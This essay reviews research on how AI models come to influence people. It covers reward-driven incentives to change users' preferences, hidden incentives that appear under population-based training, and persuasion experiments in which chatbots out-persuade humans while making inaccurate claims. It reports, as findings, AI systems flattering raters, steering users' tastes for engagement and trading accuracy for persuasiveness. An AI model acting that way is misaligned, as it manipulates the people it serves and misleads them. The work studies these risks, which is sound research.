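A longer horizon does not always lead to more influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, distinguish three effects:

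- More kinds of influence become possible, because some take many steps.
- Influence that costs something at first has time to pay off. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first such recommendation, which scores −100, but once he has changed, each one scores 100. From the third step on, this earns more than leaving him alone.
- Long-term costs become visible. Clickbait wins a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system with a horizon of one step will choose it and a more far-sighted system may not.

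They also prove a general version of Bob's case for a simplified model where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back after switching. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best the system can get without it, every optimal strategy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

### Control incentives

Only some rewards give a system a reason to influence people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a precise condition, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram includes the system's decision, the relevant facts about the world, and the system's reward. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a fact if it could change its expected reward by changing that fact alone, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. The paper proves that a diagram permits such an incentive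 exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the fact, to the reward.

A text predictor outputs probabilities for the next token, and its reward depends on a token that an author has already written. Its predictions cannot change that reward by affecting a reader, so it has no incentive to influence one.

A chat assistant's reply can affect its rating through the impression it makes on the rater. Ratings may therefore teach a model to win over raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out, as Carroll and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper. However, the rater is usually not the user. Once developers have trained a reward model and stopped updating it, the reward model scores replies without any person involved, though it may have picked up the raters' weaknesses.

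If an agent is rewarded for engagement, its reward depends on how its replies affect the user. A reply affects a person's mood, habits and opinions, which in turn affect whether the person keeps writing or comes back tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may learn to show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

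This remedy works only if the separate model predicts how the user would have behaved without being influenced. It would not help with a reward model like the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which scores replies without a real person's reaction, but whose score is a prediction of how far a reply will shift a belief.

The horizon determines how far ahead these incentives extend. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has control incentives over every later state and reward in the interaction, while a one-step learner has them only over the current one. A one-step learner can still learn to tell people what they want to hear, because agreement is rewarded within a single reply.

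Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that using the diagrams requires knowing the causal relationships, and that the diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is. The diagrams also don't show what a particular model is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives, which concern what the best possible strategy would gain, from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its strategy.

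### Predictions that change what they predict

Text predictors do affect people once they are in use. People publish text that models helped to write, and developers may collect that text to train the next model. Perdomo and colleagues began the study of predictions that change their own outcomes, called performative prediction, in 2020. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) develops it further.

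Suppose a charity's website shows visitors a forecast of the share of them who will give. Only 10% would give without a forecast, but people partly follow the crowd, so the share who give is 10% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 10% leads 15% to give. After the charity retrains the model on this result, the model forecasts 15%, and 17.5% give. With more rounds of retraining, the forecast settles at 20%, and 20% give. This forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning that it best fits the outcomes it helps to produce. The model's forecasts have doubled the rate of giving, although no training step rewarded the model for raising it.

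A learner whose score took account of its own effects would not settle on the stable forecast of 20%. If a gift counts as 1 and no gift as 0, the average squared error per visitor at that forecast is 0.16. A forecast of 0% would leave 10% of visitors giving, and its average squared error would be only 0.10. The 0% forecast is wrong, but it makes people behave more alike, so they are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves a more extreme result of this kind, that a predictor can match the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest expected loss.

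Developers who retrain a text predictor on new text are in the same position as the charity. Each model fits whatever text exists, including text its predecessors influenced, and any influence is a side effect. That could change if something compared the models across rounds and kept the ones with the best results.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of adding such a comparison. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not. For example, a recommender trained only to get the next click would not normally learn to change its users' tastes over several weeks.

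The comparison used population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The learners' discount was 0, so they should always have defected, and those without an outer loop almost always did. With population-based training as the outer loop, they often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, especially when populations were large and comparisons were frequent. In a similar test with a simple prediction task, a learner could reduce its future error by making a bad prediction now, and the outer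 loop again led learners to do this.

Even without an outer loop, one learner using a method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation tended to coincide with the better situation that its earlier cooperation had created. This is the same mistake as in the donor letters example, even though this system learned from its own actions.

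They also simulated a news site in which reading about a topic always increased interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers built the influence into the simulation, so the experiment gives no evidence about how easily real readers change. It does show that a developer can bring out an incentive to change users without altering the performance measure.

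One proposal was to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment, so that a learner that gave something up for a later gain would not be there to receive it. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not on the news site.

Chatbot companies may already have weaker outer loops. Han and colleagues suggest that developers could block the release of any model that would receive fewer hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chat models for engagement, reports that models predicting users' behaviour also help to check new versions before release. Choosing versions this way could favour some that influence users over weeks, even if each was trained with a horizon of one reply. The pressure is probably slight when a company chooses among a few versions a year, since the effect in Krueger's tests grew with population size and selection frequency.

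### Noisy, late and scarce rewards

Interactive learning may still be slow because it can provide much less feedback. A text predictor gets feedback on every token, so a 1,000-token passage provides 1,000 corrections, while a conversation of the same length provides only one if the feedback is whether it ended with a gift. Olmo 3's text predictor trained on trillions of tokens, while the reward model in the political persuasion study trained on 56,283 conversations.

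The number of people needed also rises steeply as effects get smaller. The donor letters differed by 6.5 percentage points, but telling a letter that works 25% of the time from one that works 26% of the time would take about 30,000 of each. A system that tries many variations on real people would need a comparison this large for every small improvement, unless it could apply what it learned from one comparison to others.

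Rewards from users are also noisy. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that behavioural data stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, so its developers relied mainly on a preference model and used the behavioural data as a supplement. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for AI that serves people's long-term well-being, gives a commercial reason for the short horizons of current training. Companies rarely measure long-term results, and such results are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

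A late reward may also give almost no guidance about which reply to choose now. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied this with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model on real users' behaviour to predict 39 signals, from the length of the next message to whether the person would return days later. When they chose among candidate replies by predicted return alone, the median advantage of the chosen reply was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a combination of frequent signals. These scores are on different scales, but in simulated conversations, choosing by predicted return also raised predicted retention by less than half as much as choosing by the combination. A model trained on the combined signals increased retention in a live test with real users.

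Frequent signals can therefore make up for a scarce reward, but they may also change what the model learns. In the same simulations, rewarding replies only for getting users to agree produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the combination did. A developer who wanted people to come back could easily end up with a model that flatters them.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used the user's next reply as a frequent training signal. They trained customer-service agents on simulated users, with a reward for completing the task. That reward alone gives equal credit to a useful question, a mistake and the later repair. They added a smaller reward of +1 when the user confirmed something or supplied requested information, and −1 when the user objected or asked for clarification. Across nine test domains, this raised the average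 success rate by 5.91 percentage points for an eight-billion-parameter model and 10.22 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

The gains were largest in telecom support, which was not part of the reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, the telecom gains disappeared when the researchers randomised whether each reaction counted as good or bad, so the content of the reactions mattered. But this scoring may not suit persuasion, because a person who is about to change their mind may object first, and a persuader trained this way would lose reward for provoking the objection.

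Comparing replies directly is also difficult. *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional-support chatbots, starts from the problem that a fair comparison needs both replies to follow exactly the same conversation. Doing this at every turn would require exponentially more practice conversations as the conversation gets longer. Estimating the value of each turn avoids this exponential growth, but the errors can build up over a long conversation. A developer can return a user simulator to an earlier point and try another reply, but can't do this with a real person, who remembers the first attempt.

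These difficulties are least severe for persuasion in a single conversation, because an experimenter can measure the result within minutes. Testing one pair of strategies for sustained influence would take about 1,400 people, each followed for several weeks, if the strategies' effects differed as much as those of the two donor letters.

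## How far can learning from text alone go?

Text is much more plentiful than data on people's reactions, so a text predictor could become strong at influence first even if it learned much less from each example than an interactive learner would. Whether it does depends on how much of people's social skill is reflected in what they write, and on whether a model can apply what it has read to a particular person.

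### The case that reading is enough

People write down a great deal of what happens when they try to influence each other. The record of a fraud trial may include the fraudster's messages, the victim's replies and the sum the victim lost. Therapists publish case notes, sales trainers publish transcripts, and diplomats describe negotiations in their memoirs. In such text the reaction usually comes after the words that provoked it, so next-token training works directly on this probability:

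p(reaction | the people involved, what was said)

To accurately predict what many kinds of people will write, a language model has to learn patterns in how people respond, for example that someone who has paid one small fee will often pay another.

A user can apply this knowledge to persuasion by asking the model to write as a skilled negotiator. Software could also test drafts on a simulated person, as a reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested, by comparing the model's estimates of how likely that person is to agree after each one. These estimates would have the same flaw as the fundraising letters, though, because whether people agree in the training text depends on who received a message as well as what it said.

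### Simulated characters

An influential view among AI safety researchers treats a text predictor as a simulator of characters. The model's role is roughly that of the laws of physics in a weather simulation. Given a situation, it assigns probabilities to what comes next, and software advances the simulation by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. A swindler and his victim can appear in the same passage with opposite aims. On this view the aims belong to the characters, and the model would write either one as the winner if the story made that likely.

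A model trained only to predict text can imitate a persuader as skilled as its knowledge allows, but its training doesn't favor imitating the best one. If the prompt reads like the work of an average salesman, the most accurate continuation is average too. The model may also stop imitating the persuader when the scene changes, which would be a problem for a scheme that takes weeks.

Safety researchers have proposed distinguishing a predictor from an agent by filling the prompt with examples of the model performing badly. An agent should still try to do well, while a predictor should infer that it is continuing a bad performer's work and keep performing badly. By the same logic, a predictor whose first three arguments failed to persuade may make the fourth one weak too.

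In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a model trained to predict human text isn't limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. His example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as 8,633 has to factor it to predict the rest. Predicting a conversation is similarly harder than taking part in it. A customer only has to react naturally, while the model has to predict him, the next customer and the salesman from a few lines about each.

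The argument is about how hard the task is, and critics replied that a task without a ceiling tells us little about what level of ability training will produce. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors of their next sensation in the same sense that AIs are next-token predictors, so the label tells us little about what either can do.

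### Could a predictor start to manipulate?

A pure text predictor is sometimes called consequence-blind because it has no incentive to influence readers, but its output can still do harm. If a user asks for a fraudster's next message, the model will write a convincing one, and a victim who believes it loses as much money as if the model had intended to deceive them.

In 2019 Byrnes asked whether a predictor might become manipulative without being asked. He imagined scientists asking a predictor to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then training it on journal articles about whatever material it names. Suppose the articles on pyrite are confusing and those on hematite are clear. If the system chooses its answer by how coherent the whole story is, including the articles that follow, it may answer "hematite" because those articles are easier to predict.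 It would then be choosing its answer partly for the answer's effect on the world.

One reply was that this depends on how the system produces its answer. Suppose the system gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4, and the most likely article to follow has a probability of one in a million after "pyrite" and one in a thousand after "hematite". A program that searches for the most probable sequence of answer and article compares 0.0000006 with 0.0004 and picks hematite. A program that draws one word at a time, as chatbots normally do, answers pyrite 60% of the time, because the text that comes later doesn't affect the draw.

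The same commenter argued that ordinary training would discourage such tricks because it moves the model towards predicting the actual next token. A strange output would count as an error where it occurred, even if it made later text more predictable.

Byrnes accepted that a consistent predictor would not make the pyrite mistake and that training does not reward manipulation as such, but he thought manipulation could still arise as a side effect of useful habits. Even choosing between "a" and "an" requires a guess about the following word, and a system that looks for patterns everywhere might notice patterns in its own situation. Another reader pointed out that a model trained only to predict the next token from the previous ones gains nothing by looking ahead, though one trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text might.

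The objections are fairly strong for text predictors as developers build them today, because a model's answers do not determine what it reads next in pretraining. Byrnes himself proposed fixing the data in advance as one remedy. His scenario would also give the system a motive to steer towards predictable text but little skill at steering people, because it would have had no practice.

### Learning to experiment by reading

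Influencing a particular person well requires finding things out about them, which is a kind of experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* tested whether a system can learn to experiment by studying others' experiments. In the first test, five variables affected one another through causal links that changed every round. An expert program altered each variable in turn, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A model was trained only to copy the expert's actions.

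The fourth variable never affected the fifth in the training rounds, even indirectly, but it was the main influence on the fifth in the test rounds. The model ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any round, it learned to experiment on just those five, in combinations it had never seen.

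A further test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to work out whether colour, shape or texture made an object the right choice. It first saw four worked games in which the answer was always one of two features, then played a game in which the answer was the third. It succeeded only when the worked games came with explanations and reasoning. Explanations also affected other learners, which trained on data where the right object was unusual in all three ways at once, so they could not tell from observation which feature counted. They later chose by shape if their training had included predicting explanations about shape.

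Text about influence contains many such explanations. A sales manual may explain why to ask about the budget first, and a therapist's notes may record why a question failed. But these tests used tiny causal networks, the data always included an expert who was experimenting, and the researchers had selected the four worked games for good results. They expected models with some active training to learn more robust strategies than purely passive models would.

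### Asking before telling

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a persuasion game called MindGames to test something closer to probing a person. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what others believe and want. In most tests of it, a spectator predicts what a character in a story will do, but in MindGames the player has to change what somebody believes.

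The game has three policy proposals and nine facts, which describe how each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine facts and wants one particular proposal to win. The target is a program that starts with five of the facts and always picks the proposal that best fits the values the researchers have assigned to it. Learning a particular two of the four missing facts would lead it to the persuader's choice, but learning all four would lead it to a different proposal. The program answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and the persuader may not lie.

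A persuader who reveals six facts at random, with possible repeats, succeeds about 7.5% of the time. The chance of avoiding both harmful facts is about 22%, and the chance of then having included both useful ones is about 34%. To do much better, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes, and then reveal only the two useful facts.

When the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values on the screen, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games, while the 124 human participants won 22% of theirs. When this information was hidden, people won 29%, 11 points more than o1-preview, and the model was not significantly better than the 10% that the researchers allowed for luck.

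The models' main failure was asking too little. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed about 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. The human success rate rose from 0% after one message to 29% after eight, but the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

The researchers then changed the instructions in the hidden condition. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not help o1-preview. A complete example of a successful game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%, and requiring it to choose between asking and telling at every turn raised the rate to 80%. They ran only 20 games of each variant, but the gains are large. The model could use the information once the prompt led it to ask, much as Chinchilla could experiment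 after seeing explained examples. Models without o1-preview's extended reasoning asked more questions under these prompts but did not win more often.

None of these models was trained only to predict text, and OpenAI had also trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The result therefore applies most directly to chat assistants. Their tendency not to ask questions may come partly from post-training, where a full answer tends to get a better rating than a question.

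### People are easier to persuade than the program

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that text-trained models can persuade even when they have to discover what someone wants, contrary to what the MindGames result suggests. The study tested a newer model, o3, first on the program used in MindGames, then on people paid to act on assigned values, and finally on people choosing according to their own views. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

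| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown to the persuader | 22% | 65% |
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | Shown to the persuader | 35% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with their own views | Shown to the persuader | 54% | 94% |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 37% | 43% |

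With human targets, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders when it could see the target's knowledge and values. When it could not, its lead was too small to rule out chance. The researchers discarded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the target's own values. This left small samples, and the 94% comes from 18 games.

o3 barely changed its method when people chose for themselves and their views were hidden. It asked 0.6 questions per game, against 1.3 from human persuaders, and revealed about five facts. The researchers also calculated what the program would have done after reading the same messages. In the games with hidden views and assigned values, o3's messages won over 51% of people but would have won over the program only 2% of the time. Human persuaders won over 34% of people, and their messages would also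 have won over the program 2% of the time, so they hardly relied on careful planning either.

Several things made people easier to persuade than the program. They volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader didn't need to ask. When two proposals were equally good for them, they could choose the one the persuader wanted, whereas the program always kept its first preference. A persuader could also try to change their values, as o3 did when it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. People did not have to be irrational to be persuaded. Those with assigned values almost never ended up worse off than the program would have been, and 19% of the time they did better.

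Moore and colleagues distinguish an associative grasp of other minds, which links cues to typical reactions, from a causal one that can support planning. They think o3 has the first and has not shown the second. They acknowledge that it may have failed against the program for other reasons, including limits on multi-step planning and a poor fit with a target that breaks normal conversational rules. Most text records cooperative conversations, so it may prepare a model well for ordinary people but badly for someone who reveals nothing. A wary official or a trained negotiator may behave more like the program than like a paid participant.

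### Planning without talking

Later models seem better at planning what others will believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 40 people to give fictional characters specified beliefs by moving the characters and objects between rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the kitchen, a player lets him see it there, sends him out and then moves the clock. Harder goals concerned what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combined up to three such aims.

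GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. However, its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Both models and people were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one.

This is an advance in planning, but the characters did nothing unless the player moved them, and they believed whatever they had seen, so the player had no hidden preferences to discover. In that respect the task resembles the MindGames condition in which o1-preview already excelled. Neither group tested a model released in 2026, and newer models may well have learned to ask. Their success would not show that reading was enough unless researchers could separate the effect of pretraining from that of the reinforcement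 learning that followed.

### Does more reading make a better persuader?

The closest thing to a test of text prediction alone is a study of single political messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It tested 22 openly available text predictors with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, each trained further on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions. This further training was still text prediction, with no ratings or rewards. The study also included two commercial chat assistants, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The 24 models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words each on ten US policy issues, and 25,982 American adults gave their opinions after reading one message or none.

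A model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Effects rose with the logarithm of model size. On the fitted line, each extra point takes a model about 2.2 times as large. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the two commercial models, and no model was significantly better than the human-written messages.

The 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, presented this pattern as a scaling law. The published version is less definite about the curve's exact shape, and a curve that flattens sooner fitted the data slightly better. If that curve holds, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over one with 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the commercial models. Another curve, which fitted less well, would allow larger models to gain perhaps five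 points.

The researchers also looked for what made larger models more persuasive. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the side it was meant to. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasion. Small models often failed at these basics and the commercial ones never did, so making models larger would improve little there. The finding is tentative because the score might stand in for some quality the researchers did not measure.

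Post-training also seemed to matter little. In a pilot, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 instruction examples persuaded people about as well as the version with Meta's full post-training. Pretraining on text and a little instruction training were therefore enough to match human writers at this task. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, had no information about the reader, and sent a single message, so they could not respond to objections. These results don't show how much size adds in live conversation, where a model can supply far more information.

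### Where reading may fall short

Training on text appears to give a model arguments, facts, a fluent style and a good idea of how people typically react. These are enough to write a competent political message, and for o3 to do well against people who were willing to talk. There is weaker evidence that training on text teaches skills that depend on one person's reactions over time.

Tailoring is a partial test of those skills, and so far it has shown no clear benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI-written message with messages customised to the reader and with interaction meant to make the reader think harder about the issue. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. This could be because the models adapted poorly, or because adapting adds little when the aim is to shift a stated opinion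 once. The result may not hold for fraud, where the target has to hand over money.

Waiting is harder still to learn from text. A memoir can cover three months of silence in the words "by the spring he trusted me". A language model can learn that patient fraudsters wait, and can even write a plan that includes waiting. But text rarely records the days when nothing happened, or the signs that led the fraudster to hold off writing.

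## Does size, training or conversation add most to persuasion?

In live conversation, a model trained on text can answer objections, and its developers can learn from how people respond. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on both. It tested 19 models and varied their size, post-training and instructions, and the information they had about the person they were talking to.

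The researchers recruited British adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a policy, for example a commitment to net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more, before and after a text conversation with a model instructed to win their support for it. Conversations could last from two to ten exchanges and averaged seven, which took nine minutes. The three studies had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. The conversations covered 707 policies.

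The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The table shows how much each change added.

| What the researchers changed | Added shift in opinion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| Ten times as much computing power for pretraining | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
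| An instruction to argue with facts, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on copies of successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

### What conversation adds

A message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people about 50% more. A message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and the paper reports that a conversation moved people 41% more, though its own figures give 48%.

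Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction or tailoring in two experiments run in May 2024. GPT-4 argued against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration, and of 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. It did so through a generic message, a tailored message, or one of two six-turn conversations. One conversation was an argument and the other a "motivational interview", in which the model encourages people to find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Each experiment was large enough to detect a difference of two points, so a gain as big as the British one should have shown up.

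The two experiments used different models, countries and topics, but the content of the conversations may matter more. Argyle and colleagues kept the content and quality of the arguments similar in all four conditions to isolate the effect of the format. In the British studies, someone who kept talking could keep receiving new facts. If conversation persuades mainly by delivering more material, keeping the material constant would remove most of its advantage.

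The British studies found a small benefit from tailoring. The researchers put participants' first ratings and written reasons into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that came with details such as age, party and education. No method added more than one point.

In all these experiments, the model's parameters stayed fixed while it talked, and nothing carried over from one participant to the next. The gain from conversation therefore came from using a model interactively, and we can't infer from it whether a model that had learned interactively would do better.

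### Larger models and newer post-training

Persuasiveness rose steadily with model size when the researchers kept post-training the same. They trained ten open text predictors, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, on the same 100,000 ordinary chats. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points of persuasion. Training on example chats is still text prediction, so this is good evidence that more pretraining makes text predictors more persuasive in conversation as well as in single messages, where the returns diminish.

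Among commercial models, a tenfold increase in size added only 0.32 points, and the true figure could be zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.51 points and Grok 3 by 9.05, although outside estimates suggest they used about five and twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o.

The largest gap was between two versions of GPT-4o that researchers think are the same size. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version beat the August 2024 version by 3.50 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from size alone.

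OpenAI has not published exactly how the two versions' training differed. The gain could have come from better example replies, raters' preferences, or a habit of writing fuller answers. It did not come from the update trained partly on users' thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI released and withdrew a month later, in April 2025. The gain shows that post-training can matter more than size, but not that learning from people's reactions produced the improvement.

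### Copying successful conversations or predicting success

One part of the project comes close to comparing learning from text with learning from reactions. The researchers reused the conversations from their first study to improve two open models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

One method trained the Llama models to imitate successful conversations. The researchers dropped conversations held by the weakest models, then used each remaining participant's starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party to predict how far their opinion would move. They kept the quarter of conversations that exceeded this prediction by the most, and trained the models to predict the text of about 9,000 of them. This is the same kind of learning as pretraining, but on much more carefully chosen text. It added 0.26 points, which could easily be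 due to chance.

The other method was to predict how persuasive each reply would be. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations, each cut off at every possible turn. For each fragment, it was trained to predict how far the participant's opinion would move by the end of the conversation. It was also trained to predict the participant's next message, whether they would give the last reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. In the new experiment, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest.

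Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points to the open models' effect of 7.3 points. The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the smaller Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained nothing in one study and 0.80 points in the next, an average of 0.63.

A rough calculation shows what this kind of selection can achieve. Suppose the true effects of the replies a model might write at some point in a conversation follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of ρ with those effects. Choosing the best-looking of k replies then gains, on average,

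gain = mₖ × ρ × σ

where mₖ is the average highest value among k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000, so extra candidates help slowly. If a model's replies are all much alike, σ is small and there is little to choose between. The researchers suggest that this is why commercial models gained less.

The reward model learned from finished conversations, and neither it nor the persuading model changed during the test, so this was not reinforcement learning on live participants. The software filtered the persuading model's replies without making the good ones more likely next time. Live reinforcement learning could make a reply common even if the original model would write it only once in ten thousand attempts. Such a reply would almost never appear among 12 candidates.

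In the experiment, learning from reactions worked better than copying successes, but the comparison was not entirely even. The reward model was trained on six times as many conversations as the copying models, including the failures. It was also a version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model was choosing the smaller Llama's replies. The experiment did not include a condition in which an ordinary GPT-4o chose the replies, which would have shown how much the training on reactions contributed.

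Copying may also have failed because of noise. How far a person's rating moves depends heavily on their mood and attention, which the researchers' adjustments could not capture. The top quarter of conversations probably included many participants who were easy to move that day, and a model that copies those conversations learns little about what moved them. A reward model can average out these differences across many thousands of people, most of whom barely changed their minds.

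### The number of claims

The instruction that worked best told the model to act as a canvasser who specialises in information, evidence and context. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to listen at length before arguing, or to appeal to the participant's moral values, moved opinion less than the simple instruction.

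To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable factual claim, 466,769 in all. Across instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise.

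Models get most of their facts from pretraining, so this result fits the view that a model can gain much of its persuasiveness from reading. Instructions and post-training would then work largely by getting the model to use what it had read. The reward model did lead the open models to make more factual claims, but only 1.15 more per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. It must also have selected for something else, such as which facts to use or when to use them.

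Persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy by about two points, while copying successful conversations raised it by about five. False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

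The researchers also estimated how far someone could move opinion by combining the best model, instruction, training and personal information. The 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

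### Chat assistants against expert persuaders

If the number of claims matters this much, AI should have an advantage over people, who type more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

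The researchers sought out strong human opponents for the AI. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against it. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The most successful persuaders in these groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

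| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers chosen by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own study. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points. The researchers also estimated each person's ability, and none of the 318 estimates from the first two studies was higher than the AI's.

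The AI persuaders were the chat assistants Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers prompted them to use the fact-based strategy from the 2025 study and report no extra training for persuasion. The assistants still beat everyone, though nobody outside the companies can rule out that some of their post-training happened to reward persuasive answers.

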